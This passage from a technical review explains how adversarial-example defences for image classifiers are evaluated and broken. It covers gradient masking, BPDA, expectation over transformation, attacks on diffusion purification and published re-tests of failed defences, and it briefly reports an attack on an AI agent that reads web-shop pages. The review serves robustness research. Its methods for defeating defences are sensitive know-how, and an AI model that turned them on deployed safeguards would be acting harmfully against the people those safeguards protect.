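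For their main results, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues report the accuracy under whichever version of the attack lowered it most. This is a sensible safeguard against the reversal, and counting an image as an error if any version succeeds would have made it stronger without extra computation.

The order isn't the same in every network experiment. In the earlier workshop paper by Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, with ε = 0.25 and ρ = 3%, the defended network had 88.76% accuracy under the semi-white-box attack and 84.04% under the white-box attack, which is the expected order at a larger budget. That experiment used a different wavelet, and its semi-white-box attack may not match the version that ignores the front end only in the gradient. Either difference could change the budget at which the order reverses, so a tester can't assume that a budget avoids the reversal because it did in another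 experiment.

### Does the reversed region matter?

Gopalakrishnan and colleagues argue that the reversed region is "not of practical interest", because a front end with a large ρ removes too little of the perturbation to be worth using and a perturbation with a large ε is visible. This is a fair defence of their main figures for the linear classifier, since the white-box attack was stronger at ρ = 2% and ε = 0.1.

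The argument about ε is weaker for neural networks. The thesis reports accuracy under PGD for the front end alone and for the same network architecture with adversarial training instead:

| Budget ε | Front end | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 92.18% | 95.83% |
| 0.2 | 61.04% | 92.95% |
| 0.3 | 13.15% | 90.57% |

At ε = 0.3 the perturbation is easy to see, but the adversarially trained network still classified nine images in ten correctly under the same attack, so it is reasonable to expect a defence to work at this budget. According to Gopalakrishnan, the front end's accuracy fell to 13.15% partly because the high-SNR condition failed. The same failure caused the reversal.

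The argument about ρ has a different weakness. The defender has to choose a value for ρ, and Marzi and colleagues chose 2%. A defender who chooses by comparing accuracies under an attack that gets weaker as ρ grows will overrate the larger values, and may pick a front end because the attack fails against it.

With the four-pixel image, a tester could make this mistake when choosing between K = 1 and K = 2. The clean scores are 3 and 5.55, and with b = 0 the score is also the margin. The table shows how much of the margin each attack removes at ε = 0.2:

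| Attack | K = 1 | K = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| White-box formula | 15% | 25% |
| Semi-white-box | 20% | 25% |
| Best perturbation | 32% | 25% |

Both attacks make K = 1 look more robust than K = 2, but the best perturbation removes a larger share of the margin at K = 1. Running both attacks and keeping the worse result doesn't reveal this, because that still removes only 20% of the margin at K = 1, compared with 25% at K = 2. The small-step attack does reveal it, because it lowers the margin at K = 1 by 0.93, or 31%.

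In this example the mistake favours the smaller K, because K = 1 has the small gap. On the digits, judging by the published curves, the white-box attack seems to get weaker as ρ rises, so the mistake would favour larger values of ρ. If the attack overstates accuracy by more at each higher ρ, the true best value for the 3s and 7s is 2% or lower. A tester could check this by repeating the comparison at ρ = 1% and 2% with the small-step attack, keeping the most damaging perturbation for each image.

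## Misleading gradients in neural networks and randomised defences

On a linear classifier, the white-box attack failed where it relied on a formula that no longer held. Attacks on neural networks rely on gradients, and a defence can mask these, so that they are missing, random or misleading, without making the network any harder to fool. An attack that follows masked gradients fails even though adversarial examples exist.

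### How a defence masks its gradients

Suppose a front end rounds each pixel to the nearest multiple of 0.25 and passes the result to a linear classifier with weights (3, −1, 2, 2) and b = 0. An image whose four pixels are all 0.5 comes through unchanged and scores 3. If the attacker changes one pixel to 0.51, the front end still outputs 0.5 and the score stays at 3. The gradient is therefore zero at every pixel, so PGD never changes the image.

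The classifier is still vulnerable. With ε = 0.2, the attacker can change the image to (0.3, 0.7, 0.3, 0.3), which the front end rounds to (0.25, 0.75, 0.25, 0.25), and the score falls to 1. Without the front end, the score would have fallen only to 1.4, so the rounding makes the worst case slightly worse even though it stops PGD.

Training can also mask gradients. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) found that networks trained on one-step attacks learn a loss that curves sharply near each image. The slope at the image therefore misdirects a one-step white-box attack, but perturbations computed on a separate, undefended network still cause errors.

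The gradient of the sparsifying front end is misleading in a subtler way. It is the projection onto the coefficients the front end keeps, and it is exact until the support changes. It contains no information about which coefficient is about to enter the support, so the white-box attack targeted the wrong coefficients.

### Replacing a step that has no useful gradient

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, introduced backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) for such defences. Computing a gradient takes two passes. The forward pass runs from the image to the loss, and the backward pass returns from the loss to the image, multiplying by the derivative of each step on the way. BPDA keeps the real defence in the forward pass and replaces its derivative in the backward pass with that of a smoother function. If the front end returns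 something close to its input, the simplest substitute is the identity, whose derivative is 1. The attack then repeats four steps:

1. Run the current image through the real front end and the classifier.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the front end's output.
3. Treat this as the gradient with respect to the image.
4. Take a PGD step along its sign.

In the rounding example, step 2 recovers the direction of the weights. With a step size of 0.05, the pixels reach 0.4 and 0.6 after two updates, and the score is still 3 because the front end outputs 0.5 everywhere. BPDA continues, and the third update moves the pixels to 0.35 and 0.65. These round to 0.25 and 0.75, and the score drops to 1.

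For a linear classifier, BPDA with the identity gives the same perturbation as the semi-white-box attack because the weights are the same at every point. The two can differ for a neural network because BPDA computes the gradient at the front end's output image.

BPDA still works on current systems. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested an AI agent that reads web-shop pages through a JPEG compression step. The agent's accuracy was 40.0% (uncertainty interval 28.3–51.7%) when the attacker didn't know about the compression, and fell to 8.3% (1.7–16.7%) when the attacker used BPDA to attack through it. The test covered only 60 pages, but the intervals do not overlap.

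### The sparsifying front end on a four-layer network

In their workshop paper, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues attacked a four-layer network that classifies all ten MNIST digits, with ε = 0.25 and ρ = 3%. The network had 99.38% accuracy on clean images without the front end. Under attack, the accuracies were:

| Attack | No defence | Front end |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 19.45% | 89.75% |
| Semi-white-box, locally linear | 8.87% | 88.76% |
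| White-box, locally linear | 8.87% | 84.04% |

FGSM does the least damage because it does not aim at a single wrong class. Let wₖ be the network's local weights for class k, pₖ the probability it assigns to that class, and t the true class. The FGSM perturbation works out as

e = ε sgn(Σ pₖ(wₖ − w_t)), summed over the wrong classes k.

This is a weighted average of the directions towards all the wrong classes, and those directions can conflict. Suppose an image has two pixels and two equally probable wrong classes, with directions (3, −2) and (−1, 4). FGSM increases both pixels, which raises the two classes' scores relative to the true class by ε and 3ε. An attacker who aimed at either class alone would raise that class's relative score by 5ε.

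All three attacks perturb the image once. In the longer paper's test at ε = 0.2, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues found that PGD with 100 restarts reduced accuracy with the front end to 61.04%, far below the accuracy under any one-step attack.

The earlier comparison of gradient substitutes on this network showed that none is best for every attack. Ignoring the front end in the gradient (BPDA with the identity) was the strongest choice for FGSM but not for PGD. A tester who picked the best substitute for FGSM and reused it for PGD would have reported 64.62% instead of 61.04%.

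Running an attack for longer did not make up for a poor search. The table gives the accuracy under iterative FGSM with the identity substitute, for different numbers and sizes of steps:

| Number of steps | Step size 0.01 | Step size 0.05 | Step size 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80.84% | 75.52% | 75.32% |
| 100 | 75.13% | 75.17% | 75.02% |
| 1,000 | 74.97% | 75.10% | 75.02% |

Accuracy stays close to 75% from 100 steps onwards, which a tester might mistake for the limit of the attack. PGD with the same substitute, 100 steps and a step size of 0.05 reduced accuracy to 64.62%, more than ten percentage points lower, because it started from 100 random points instead of the clean image.

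Gopalakrishnan and colleagues offer an explanation based on the network's ReLU units. While no unit switches, the score of a two-class network is w(x)·x − b(x), where w(x) and b(x) depend only on which units are on. A perturbation e changes the score by

w(x + e)·e + [(w(x + e) − w(x))·x − (b(x + e) − b(x))].

The first term is the linear shift. The bracket in the second term is zero unless some units switch. For random weights and small steps, nearly all units provably stay as they were, so an attack that starts at the clean image mainly increases the first term. A random start can switch many units at once, so that the second term also contributes.

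### The sparse-coding front end under adaptive attack

Bakiskan et al.'s 2021 front end is harder to attack with gradients because it outputs little more than signs. It compares each image patch with a large set of learned patterns, or atoms, and keeps the T largest coefficients. A kept coefficient with atom d becomes ±‖d‖₁ if its absolute value is at least βε‖d‖₁, and zero otherwise. Since β is greater than 1 and the attacker can change a coefficient by at most ε‖d‖₁, a coefficient that is zero in the clean image cannot cross the threshold.

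The output changes only in jumps, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere. Bakiskan and colleagues replaced the jumps with a smooth curve in the backward pass, which gave a stronger attack than the identity did. They also let the gradient flow through the largest U coefficients, with U greater than T, so that the attack receives some information about coefficients that might enter the support. The accuracies for two small values of T show how much the settings matter:

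| Attack on CIFAR-10 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 steps, 10 restarts | 44.79% | 47.89% |
| The same, with U = 2T | 48.26% | 47.81% |
| 1,000 smaller steps, 1 restart | 59.91% | 61.35% |
| 40 steps, 100 restarts | 34.89% | 37.48% |
| 40 steps, 100 restarts, U = 2T | 37.83% | 37.92% |

Restarts mattered most, as on the MNIST network. The wider gradient weakened the attack for T = 1 but was part of the strongest attack for T = 15, the value used in the main comparison. That attack reduced accuracy to the 37.33% reported earlier, below that of adversarial training at the same ℓ∞ budget. The front end did better than adversarial training on clean images (85.45% against 79.41%) and under perturbations limited by their total size instead of their largest entry. With an ℓ₂ limit of 0.6, for example, its accuracy was 60.47% against 52.09%.

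They also ran an attack that uses only the classifier's decisions. It needed perturbations with an average ℓ₂ norm of 3.04 to fool the defended network, compared with 0.88 for the adversarially trained one. The attack probably searched badly, so the higher figure is weak evidence of robustness. In the white-box test, PGD caused errors on 62.67% of images while changing each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values by at most 8/255, which limits the ℓ₂ norm to 1.74. For 3.04 to be the true average distance to an error, the remaining images would have to average more than 5.

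### Signs that an attack has failed

An attacker who knows more can always do at least as much damage, so some results are possible only if the stronger-looking attack was poor. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner list several:

- **A transfer or query attack does more damage than the white-box attack.** The white-box attacker could have used the same perturbation. Tramèr and colleagues' one-step-trained networks are an example. The same inversion appeared in the MNIST test of Sahay and colleagues, where the attack on a substitute network did more damage than the supposedly better-informed one.
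- **A one-step attack beats an iterative one.** The iterative attack could have stopped after one step.
- **A larger budget does not cause more errors.** Every perturbation allowed under the smaller budget is still allowed. The ATAC defence showed this sign when its accuracy under PGD rose with the budget.
- **An attack with no limit on its budget leaves some images correct.** Such an attacker could replace the image with one from another class.
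- **Random noise finds errors that the gradient attack misses.**

*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) proposes six automatic checks that examine the attack's run instead of its final score. One detects missing gradients, and another detects a "silent success", in which the attack reaches an adversarial example but returns a later image that the classifier gets right.

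A defence that shows none of these signs can still be weaker than it looks. Bakiskan and colleagues checked that a large enough budget reduced accuracy to zero. On the MNIST front end, iterative FGSM beat FGSM, and an attack without a fixed budget reduced accuracy to 0.92%, although 94.18% of its images fell outside ε = 0.2. Both results suggest that the gradients were not misleading, but a tester could not have learned from them that iterative FGSM was missing further errors that random restarts found.

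### Averaging over a random defence

Some defences make a random choice for each input, such as adding noise to the image. The gradient then changes from one run to the next, and a step that increases the loss for one random draw may reduce it for another. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) introduced the usual remedy, expectation over transformation (EOT), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*. The attacker maximises the average loss over the defence's random draws. Since the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, each attack step is simple:

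1. Draw n random choices, just as the defence would.
2. Run the current image through the defence with each choice and compute the n gradients.
3. Average them.
4. Take a PGD step along the sign of the average, then start again with new draws.

The number of draws matters when the randomness is large. If the average gradient at each pixel is a tenth of its standard deviation between draws, and the variation is normal, a single draw gives the right sign at 54% of pixels. For a linear classifier whose weights all have the same size, a perturbation with these signs produces only 8% of the largest possible shift, because the wrong signs cancel most of the right ones. Averaging 20 draws gives about a third of the largest shift, and 128 draws give 74%. Taking many steps partly compensates for averaging few draws, since the errors in successive steps also tend to cancel.

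If a defence is both random and non-differentiable, the attacker can combine EOT with BPDA. When the randomness is mild, a few draws may be enough. In the web-shop test, an attack that averaged over two noise draws per step reduced accuracy behind a simple noise defence from 39.6% to 12.1%.

### What full knowledge means when the defence is random

A white-box attacker knows the whole defence, but a randomised defence makes its random draws only when it runs. The attacker might know only the distribution of the noise or might know the actual draw. Puranik, Madhow and Pedarsani (2021), in *Generalized Likelihood Ratio Test for Adversarially Robust Hypothesis Testing*, call these attackers noise-agnostic and noise-aware. In their model the noise is part of the data, not the defence, and the classifier observes the sum of a class mean, the perturbation and Gaussian noise. The noise-agnostic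 attacker picks the perturbation most likely to cause an error. The noise-aware attacker sees the noise first and picks a perturbation for that draw.

With two classes, they prove that the same perturbation is optimal for both attackers against their classifier. This can happen with a linear classifier, for example, because the noise shifts the score by an amount the attacker can't change, so −yε sgn(w) is the best perturbation whatever the noise. Knowing the noise can help when the noise affects which perturbation is best. With several classes, for instance, it may determine which wrong class is closest.

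The same distinction applies when the defence supplies the noise. Suppose that a front end chooses between two bases at random with equal probability, and that for some image one perturbation defeats the first basis and a different one defeats the second, but none defeats both. An attacker who knows only the probabilities succeeds half the time. An attacker who knows the draw always succeeds. In general,

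maxₑ Prᵣ(error) ≤ Eᵣ[maxₑ 1(error)],

where r is the random draw and 1(error) is 1 if the decision is wrong and 0 otherwise. The left side is the best that the first attacker can do on an image, and the right side is the best that the second can do.

Worst-case error therefore has no single meaning for a random defence until the tester says which attacker is meant. It also matters how often the attacker may try. If each run on a perturbed image fails independently with some fixed probability, three ways of counting give very different results:

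| Chance that one run fails | Chance that at least one of ten runs fails | Chance that more than half of ten runs fail |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | under 0.1% |
| 30% | 97% | 5% |
| 60% | over 99.9% | 63% |

The middle column applies to a spam filter, where a sender can resubmit the same message and needs to get through only once. The last column applies to a defender who runs the defence ten times and takes a majority vote.

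### Diffusion purification

These choices have changed the reported robustness of one popular family of defences by tens of percentage points. A diffusion model is a neural network that generates images by starting from noise and removing a little of it at a time. Diffusion purification uses such a model as a front end. It first adds random noise to the input,

xₜ = √α x + √(1 − α) z,

where z is Gaussian noise and α shrinks as the number of noising steps t grows. The model then removes the noise step by step, and the classifier receives the result. DiffPure, which Nie and colleagues proposed in 2022, is the standard example.

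Diffusion-based purification needs to add enough noise to drown out the perturbation, but not so much that the model can't restore the picture. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) uses a schedule in which 100 steps add noise with a variance of about 0.10, or a standard deviation of about 0.32. If pixels run from −1 to 1, as is usual for these models, that is about five times the largest change that a budget of 8/255 allows.

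*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Liu and Wei, 2025) reports that purification moved attacked CIFAR-10 images farther from the clean originals, raising the ℓ₂ distance from 1.08 to 3.64. Most of the change came from the purifier's own noise. With that noise held fixed, purification shrank a cloud of slightly different inputs around one image from a radius of 1.00 to 0.24. The purifier moves these inputs away from the original image but closer to each other, so less of the attacker's perturbation reaches the classifier.

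### How the reported robustness fell

A purifier may run its network a hundred times for one image. Exact gradients require the attacker to keep the intermediate results of every run, which quickly exhausts the memory of a graphics processor. Researchers have used four ways around this:

- **BPDA** skips the purifier in the backward pass.
- **The adjoint method** recovers the gradient by solving a second differential equation, and depends on the accuracy of the numerical solver.
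- **A surrogate process** removes the same amount of noise in fewer steps, so that its exact gradient fits in memory.
- **Checkpointing** stores only the image after each step and recomputes the rest when needed. It gives exact gradients but takes about twice as long.

Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method and reported 70.64% accuracy for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. Lee and Kim ran PGD with EOT using both the adjoint method and a surrogate process. Accuracy was 74.38% with the first and 46.84% with the second, so the gradient accounted for a difference of more than 27 points. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, and Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, then used checkpointing:

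| Test of DiffPure | Gradient | How the tester counted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | Adjoint | One purification | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim | BPDA | One purification | 81.45% |
| Lee and Kim | Surrogate | One purification | 46.84% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Exact | One purification | 48.05% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Exact | Majority of 10 | 39.45% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Exact | Worst of 10 | 17.19% |
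| Du and colleagues | BPDA | One purification | 80.39% |
| Du and colleagues | Exact | One purification | 45.69% |
| Du and colleagues | Exact | Average of 50 | 42.75% |
| Liu and Wei | PGD with EOT | One purification | 59.3% |
| Liu and Wei | PGD, noise draw known | The same draw | 23.7% |

The tests used different classifiers and only a few hundred images each. With 256 images, an accuracy near 40% has a standard error of about three points, so the results for surrogate and exact gradients are indistinguishable here. BPDA clearly fails, because its identity substitute assumes that the front end returns roughly what it received, and the purifier moves the image several times further than the attacker did. Du and colleagues found an even larger gap for a purifier built on an energy-based model, which repeats 1,500 small random steps. Its accuracy was 49.80% under BPDA and 6.08% under exact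 gradients.

Code meant to compute exact gradients can also contain errors. Kassis and colleagues found faults in earlier checkpointing code, such as rounding that made the purifier run at slightly different time steps in the forward and backward passes. BPDA, which only approximates the gradients, had already proved stronger than an earlier attack with supposedly exact ones, which suggested a problem. Counting the worst of ten purifications, DiffPure had 32.81% accuracy under BPDA and 36.91% under the earlier attack, though the latter used plain PGD, so the comparison was not quite like for like. With corrected gradients, accuracy was 17.19%.

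The largest error was in MimicDiffusion, a purifier that generates its output from pure noise and uses the input image only to guide the process. The guidance is a gradient, so the attacker needs second derivatives, which the usual software leaves out by default. MimicDiffusion's reported accuracy was 92.67%. With the missing derivatives included, it was 25.78% under a majority vote of 128 purifications and 2.73% if a single misclassified purification counted as a failure.

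A test that leaves the purifier out of the gradient, such as BPDA, can also mislead designers about guidance. GDMP, another purifier, uses guidance to steer its output towards the input image. Lee and Kim compared two similarity measures for this guidance with no guidance at all. All three versions had 74–76% accuracy under BPDA. Under PGD with EOT, accuracy was 38.44% without guidance, 24.06% with one measure and 6.88% with the other, so a designer who relied on BPDA would have missed how weak the last version was.

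Some errors made purifiers look weaker than they are. *DiffAttack* (2023) adds a second loss that pushes the purifier's intermediate images away from the values they would normally take, and in its original test DiffPure's accuracy was 46.88%. When Du and colleagues reran the attack, saved the perturbed images and purified each one 50 times, accuracy averaged 61.57%. They attribute the gap to counting an attack as successful as soon as one random run misclassifies the image, which can record a chance error as a lasting one.

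### Does averaging over the noise find the worst perturbation?

Researchers still disagree about how well EOT works on purifiers. Wang, Fu and colleagues argue in *DiffHammer* (2024) that averaging over all the noise draws can mislead the attack, so they concentrate on the vulnerable draws. Kassis and colleagues rebuilt this attack with their corrected gradients. On DiffPure with a majority vote, it left 38.28% accuracy, compared with 39.45% for ordinary EOT, a difference of three images out of 256. On GDMP it was much weaker, leaving 25.39% accuracy compared with 16.8% for EOT. This suggests that faulty gradients caused much of the problem that Wang and colleagues set out to solve.

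Liu and Wei raise a more basic objection. They regard EOT as a transfer attack, because the attacker optimises against the average over many random draws and the defender then uses a new one. EOT's perturbation had a correlation of only 0.17 with the one found by an attacker who knew the draw. Against that attacker, the classifier kept 23.7% accuracy. Liu and Wei call this the genuine robustness and attribute the rest of the measured robustness to gradient masking.

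The second half of that conclusion goes too far. The defence can draw its noise after the image arrives, so no outside attacker could know it. A perturbation that works against one draw may fail against most others, and there may be no single perturbation that works against nearly all of them. In that case the extra accuracy is real protection against an attacker with one attempt. The 23.7% is best read as the accuracy that remains if the noise leaks or becomes predictable. We don't know how much of the gap between 23.7% and 59.3% a better search could close, but the lower figures that Kassis and colleagues and Du and colleagues obtained with exact gradients suggest that it would close a good part.

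Majority voting reduces the mismatch that Liu and Wei describe, because the defender's decision then depends on many draws, as EOT assumes. But DiffPure remained vulnerable to a different kind of perturbation. Kassis and colleagues designed an attack that changes neighbouring pixels together, so that the purifier's noise hides less of the change. It limits the overall change to the image by a perceptual measure instead of limiting the change to each pixel. Even with a majority vote over 128 purifications, DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to about 3%. *TARO* (2026) confirmed the weakness on two standard purifiers, which both fell to 0.0%, and proposed a more robust one, though the test covered only 64 images. None of these figures is an error under the ε = 8/255 budget, so they don't contradict the 39.45%.

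### Do the rankings change with the number of diffusion steps?

More noising steps generally make a purifier more robust, up to a point. *ADBM* (2024) attacked DiffPure with full gradients and found that accuracy under attack rose from 42.16% at 100 steps to 49.02% at 150, while clean accuracy fell from 92.38% to 87.89%. Lee and Kim found that accuracy under attack peaked at about 200 steps. Against an attacker who knew the noise draw, Liu and Wei measured accuracy of 0.1% at 10 steps, 23.7% at 100 and 35.3% at 150.

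The ranking of two defences can also change with the number of noising steps. Lee and Kim compared DDPM, which adds fresh noise at each denoising step, with DDIM, which doesn't. At 100 noising steps DDPM was clearly more robust, with 44.77% accuracy against 37.15% for DDIM. At 200 steps they were about equal, with 50.43% for DDPM and 51.29% for DDIM, and at higher step counts DDIM was more robust.

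Attacks did more damage when they used the defence's own sampler than when they used the other one. This held for both samplers, at 100 and at 200 steps. Running more denoising steps in the attack, which copies the defence more closely, usually made it slightly stronger, but with 200 noising steps it could make it weaker.

Repeated purification showed more clearly that modelling the defence more faithfully can weaken an attack, as it did with the sparsifying front end at large ρ. When the defence purified the image once or twice, the strongest attack modelled the same number of purifications. Against three purifications, the strongest attack modelled two, and against five it modelled three. A likely reason is that each extra purification adds randomness to the gradient, which 20 EOT draws no longer average out. Lee and Kim therefore tried several attack lengths for each defence and reported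 the lowest accuracy.

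## Defences that failed once the attacker knew them

Diffusion purifiers lost much of their reported robustness when testers computed better gradients. Many other defences for image classifiers lost theirs when later testers attacked the defence and the classifier together. Their inventors had attacked the classifier as if the defence were not there. The original tests were therefore semi-white-box and the later ones white-box, and comparing their results on the same system gives some idea of how far a semi-white-box result can be trusted.

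### Ten methods for detecting attacks

Carlini and Wagner re-tested ten detection methods in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017). Most of these methods only try to reject attacked images, not classify them correctly, so the attacker needs an image that fools both the classifier and the detector. Testers also need the detector's false positive rate, the share of clean images it rejects, because a detector that rejected everything would stop every attack.

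Carlini and Wagner used three attackers. The zero-knowledge attacker knows the classifier but is unaware of the detector, like the semi-white-box attacker of Marzi and colleagues. The perfect-knowledge attacker also knows the detector and its parameters, like their white-box attacker. The limited-knowledge attacker knows the detector's type and training method but not its parameters, and therefore trains a substitute and attacks that.

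Six of the ten methods did much worse than reported even against the zero-knowledge attacker, because Carlini and Wagner used a stronger attack than the original tests did. One detector, which reads the classifier's inner layers, caught 99% of the CIFAR-10 examples made with simple attacks such as FGSM. It caught at most 81% of those made with the stronger attack and also rejected 28% of clean images.

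The perfect-knowledge attacker defeated all ten methods. When the detector was itself a neural network, Carlini and Wagner merged it with the classifier into one function with an extra class, which scores highest whenever the detector would reject the image. They could then attack this function like an undefended classifier. They measured how far the attack had to move an image on average, using the ℓ₂ norm (the square root of the sum of the squared changes):

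| Detector | Dataset | Attacks detected, zero knowledge | Distance without the detector | Distance with it, perfect knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier retrained with a class for attacked images | MNIST | 98.5% | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Separate network that examines the image | MNIST | 98% | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| Network that reads the classifier's inner layers | CIFAR-10 | 81% | 0.169 | 0.227 |
| Disagreement between randomised runs | MNIST | 75% | 2.05 | 3.68 |

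On MNIST, the zero-knowledge test ranked the detectors in the wrong order. The randomised detector caught the smallest share of attacks in that test, but it was the hardest of the three to evade once the attacker knew about it.

The dropout detector switches off random parts of the network on each run and rejects an image if the outputs vary too much between runs. It still caught 60% of the adversarial examples from the first perfect-knowledge attack, which used a merged function. Carlini and Wagner found that this function was badly scaled for a gradient search. They replaced it with a loss summed over many fixed versions of the network, and 98% of their attacks then succeeded. On CIFAR-10, the defence made the change needed for a successful attack about five times larger, though still invisible. They consider it the only one of the ten defences they tested that was "not completely broken".

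The limited-knowledge attacker did almost as well against dropout as the perfect-knowledge attacker. On MNIST, 90% of the examples computed on a substitute also fooled the real system, and 98% did when the distance increased by another 15%. The perfect-knowledge attacker has to find a perturbation that works whichever parts of the network are switched off, and such a perturbation tends to work on a similar network too.

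Two other methods used principal component analysis. One flagged images that relied unusually heavily on the last components. It worked on MNIST only because the border pixels of the digits are almost always zero and ordinary attacks change them. On CIFAR-10, attacked and unmodified images did not differ in this way. The other method kept only the first few components, much as the fixed matrix of Steunou and colleagues does. With 25 components, a small network was nearly three times as hard to fool as with all 784, but still easier to fool than an undefended convolutional network. When Carlini and Wagner placed the same projection before a convolutional network, it did not change how hard the network was to fool.

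### Two defences from one conference

In *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, Athalye and Carlini (2018) re-tested two defences from the CVPR computer vision conference that process an image before it reaches the classifier. Pixel Deflection replaces random pixels with nearby ones and then smooths the image. The High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser passes the image through a neural network trained to remove perturbations.

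Both papers claimed white-box security, but the denoiser paper acknowledged that its attacks were "oblivious" in Carlini and Wagner's terms, so they were semi-white-box. On ImageNet, Athalye and Carlini reduced both defended classifiers to 0% accuracy with a perturbation budget of 4/255, smaller than the budgets in the original papers.

The change in the attack was small. The denoiser is an ordinary network with usable gradients and no randomness, so they ran standard PGD on the denoiser and the classifier together. For Pixel Deflection, they needed BPDA to approximate the gradient through the pixel replacement. Targeted attacks, in which the attacker chooses the wrong class in advance, succeeded 100% of the time against the denoiser and 97% against Pixel Deflection. Because Pixel Deflection is random, they counted an attack on it as successful only if it worked in at least nine out of ten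 runs.

### The sparse Fourier transform

Among these defences, the robust sparse Fourier transform is the most similar to the sparsifying front end. Bafna, Murtagh and Vyas (2018) designed it in *Thwarting Adversarial Examples* against a different attacker, who may change only t pixels but may set them to any value, as a sticker on a road sign does.

The defence also keeps the largest coefficients of an image in an orthonormal basis and retrains the network on images treated this way. Bafna and colleagues used the discrete cosine transform and kept 40 of the 784 coefficients for MNIST and 35 for Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images of the same size. Keeping the largest coefficients is not enough here, because a single pixel with an extreme value can change many of them. The defence therefore starts by assuming no changes and repeats two steps:

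1. Subtract the estimated changes from the received image and keep the k largest coefficients of the result.
2. Rebuild an image from the estimated coefficients, subtract it from the received image, and take the t largest differences as the new estimate of the attacker's changes.

Marzi and colleagues need a basis of localised functions, which limit the effect of many small changes, whereas Bafna and colleagues need functions spread evenly over the image, so that no single pixel has much influence on any coefficient. Bafna and colleagues prove that, with such a basis, if the image's other coefficients are small and t is at most of order N/k, their defence recovers the k largest coefficients almost exactly, whatever the attacker does to the t pixels. They also say that no algorithm could do this against an attacker who may change every pixel slightly.

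However, the theorem does not cover any attack on images the size of MNIST's. Its proof requires the cosine of the angle between any change to 3t pixels and any combination of 3k basis functions to be at most 0.19. With k = 40, any 120 basis functions account for 120/784, or 15%, of the squared length of a one-pixel change, averaged over all pixels. For at least one pixel, the cosine is therefore at least √0.15 = 0.39. The condition fails even when the attacker changes a single pixel, and the experiments allowed up to 55.

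Bafna and colleagues computed their attacks on the retrained network without the recovery steps. This is a semi-white-box test in exactly the sense of Marzi and colleagues, because the attacker has the weights in use. One attack changed a fixed number of pixels, and the other, by Carlini and Wagner, looked for the fewest pixels that would fool the network:

| Dataset and attack | Clean images | Attacked, no recovery | Attacked, with recovery |
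|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 55 pixels | 98.7% | 31.1% | 77.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 30 pixels | 88.5% | 24.8% | 83.1% |
| MNIST, fewest pixels | 99.0% | 0.0% | 72.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST, fewest pixels | 87.8% | 0.0% | 85.7% |

The test favoured the defence in two ways. In the fewest-pixels attack, the defence was given the number of pixels the attacker had changed in each image. That attack also aims to change as little as possible, so its images probably lie just beyond the point where the classifier's decision changes, and a small disturbance can reverse that change. When Carlini and Wagner tested a simple blur against similar examples, though with a different distance measure, it corrected 80% of them. The blur gave no protection once they included it in the attack.

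Bafna and colleagues recognised that an attacker might reverse-engineer their defence, but thought it was unclear how, since they believed it was non-differentiable. They suggested starting the recovery from random values if anyone managed it. They left the random start out of their experiments because no existing attack targeted their defence.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, found that the defence was differentiable after all. Like the sparsifying front end, it passes on the values of the coefficients it keeps, so gradients can flow through them. They reimplemented it using automatic differentiation and ran Carlini and Wagner's attack, which tries to change as few pixels as possible, on the recovery steps and the network together. The attack needed to change a median of 14.8 pixels, compared with 15 for an undefended model.

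The defence therefore added no measurable protection. If the re-test used MNIST digits, as seems likely, changing 15 pixels or fewer was enough to cause errors on about half of them. The original test had reported 93.5% accuracy at that budget. Tramèr and colleagues point to evidence that changing 25 pixels can make people read a different digit, so the original result of more than 75% accuracy at 55 pixels was already implausibly high.

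### Knowing the defence and using the knowledge

Tramèr and colleagues re-tested thirteen defences, including the sparse Fourier transform, whose history was unusual by then. They report that the share of defence papers with an adaptive attack rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Most of the thirteen had therefore already faced an attacker who knew them, but the earlier attacks used that knowledge too poorly to expose their weaknesses.

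Mixup Inference allows both effects to be measured. It blends the input with 15 images that the network assigns to other classes, then averages the scores. The network had adversarial training and 42.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 without the blending, at ε = 8/255. With it, the accuracies were:

- 63.4% when the attacker ignored the blending;
- about 57% in the inventors' adaptive test, which computed several perturbations separately and averaged them;
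- 43.9% when Tramèr and colleagues ran the gradient through the blending and averaged it at every step.

The defence's apparent gain fell from 20.9 points to 1.4. About six points of that drop came from the attacker knowing about the blending, and about thirteen came from the attacker using that knowledge well.

The table gives results for five of the other defences on CIFAR-10. The budget was about 8/255, except for the ensemble, where it was 0.01:

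| Defence | Main change in the attack | Accuracy as first reported | Accuracy in the re-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers that pass on only their largest outputs, with adversarial training | Averaged the gradient over many nearby images | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Networks trained as an error-correcting code | Removed numerically unstable steps | 57% | Under 5% |
| Ensemble trained to give diverse outputs | Took more and larger steps, then added a different attack | 48.4% | 0% |
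| Random deletion and reconstruction of pixels, with adversarial training | Averaged over the random deletions | 50% | 32% |
| One adversarially trained detector for each class | Aimed at each wrong class in turn | 55% | 37% |

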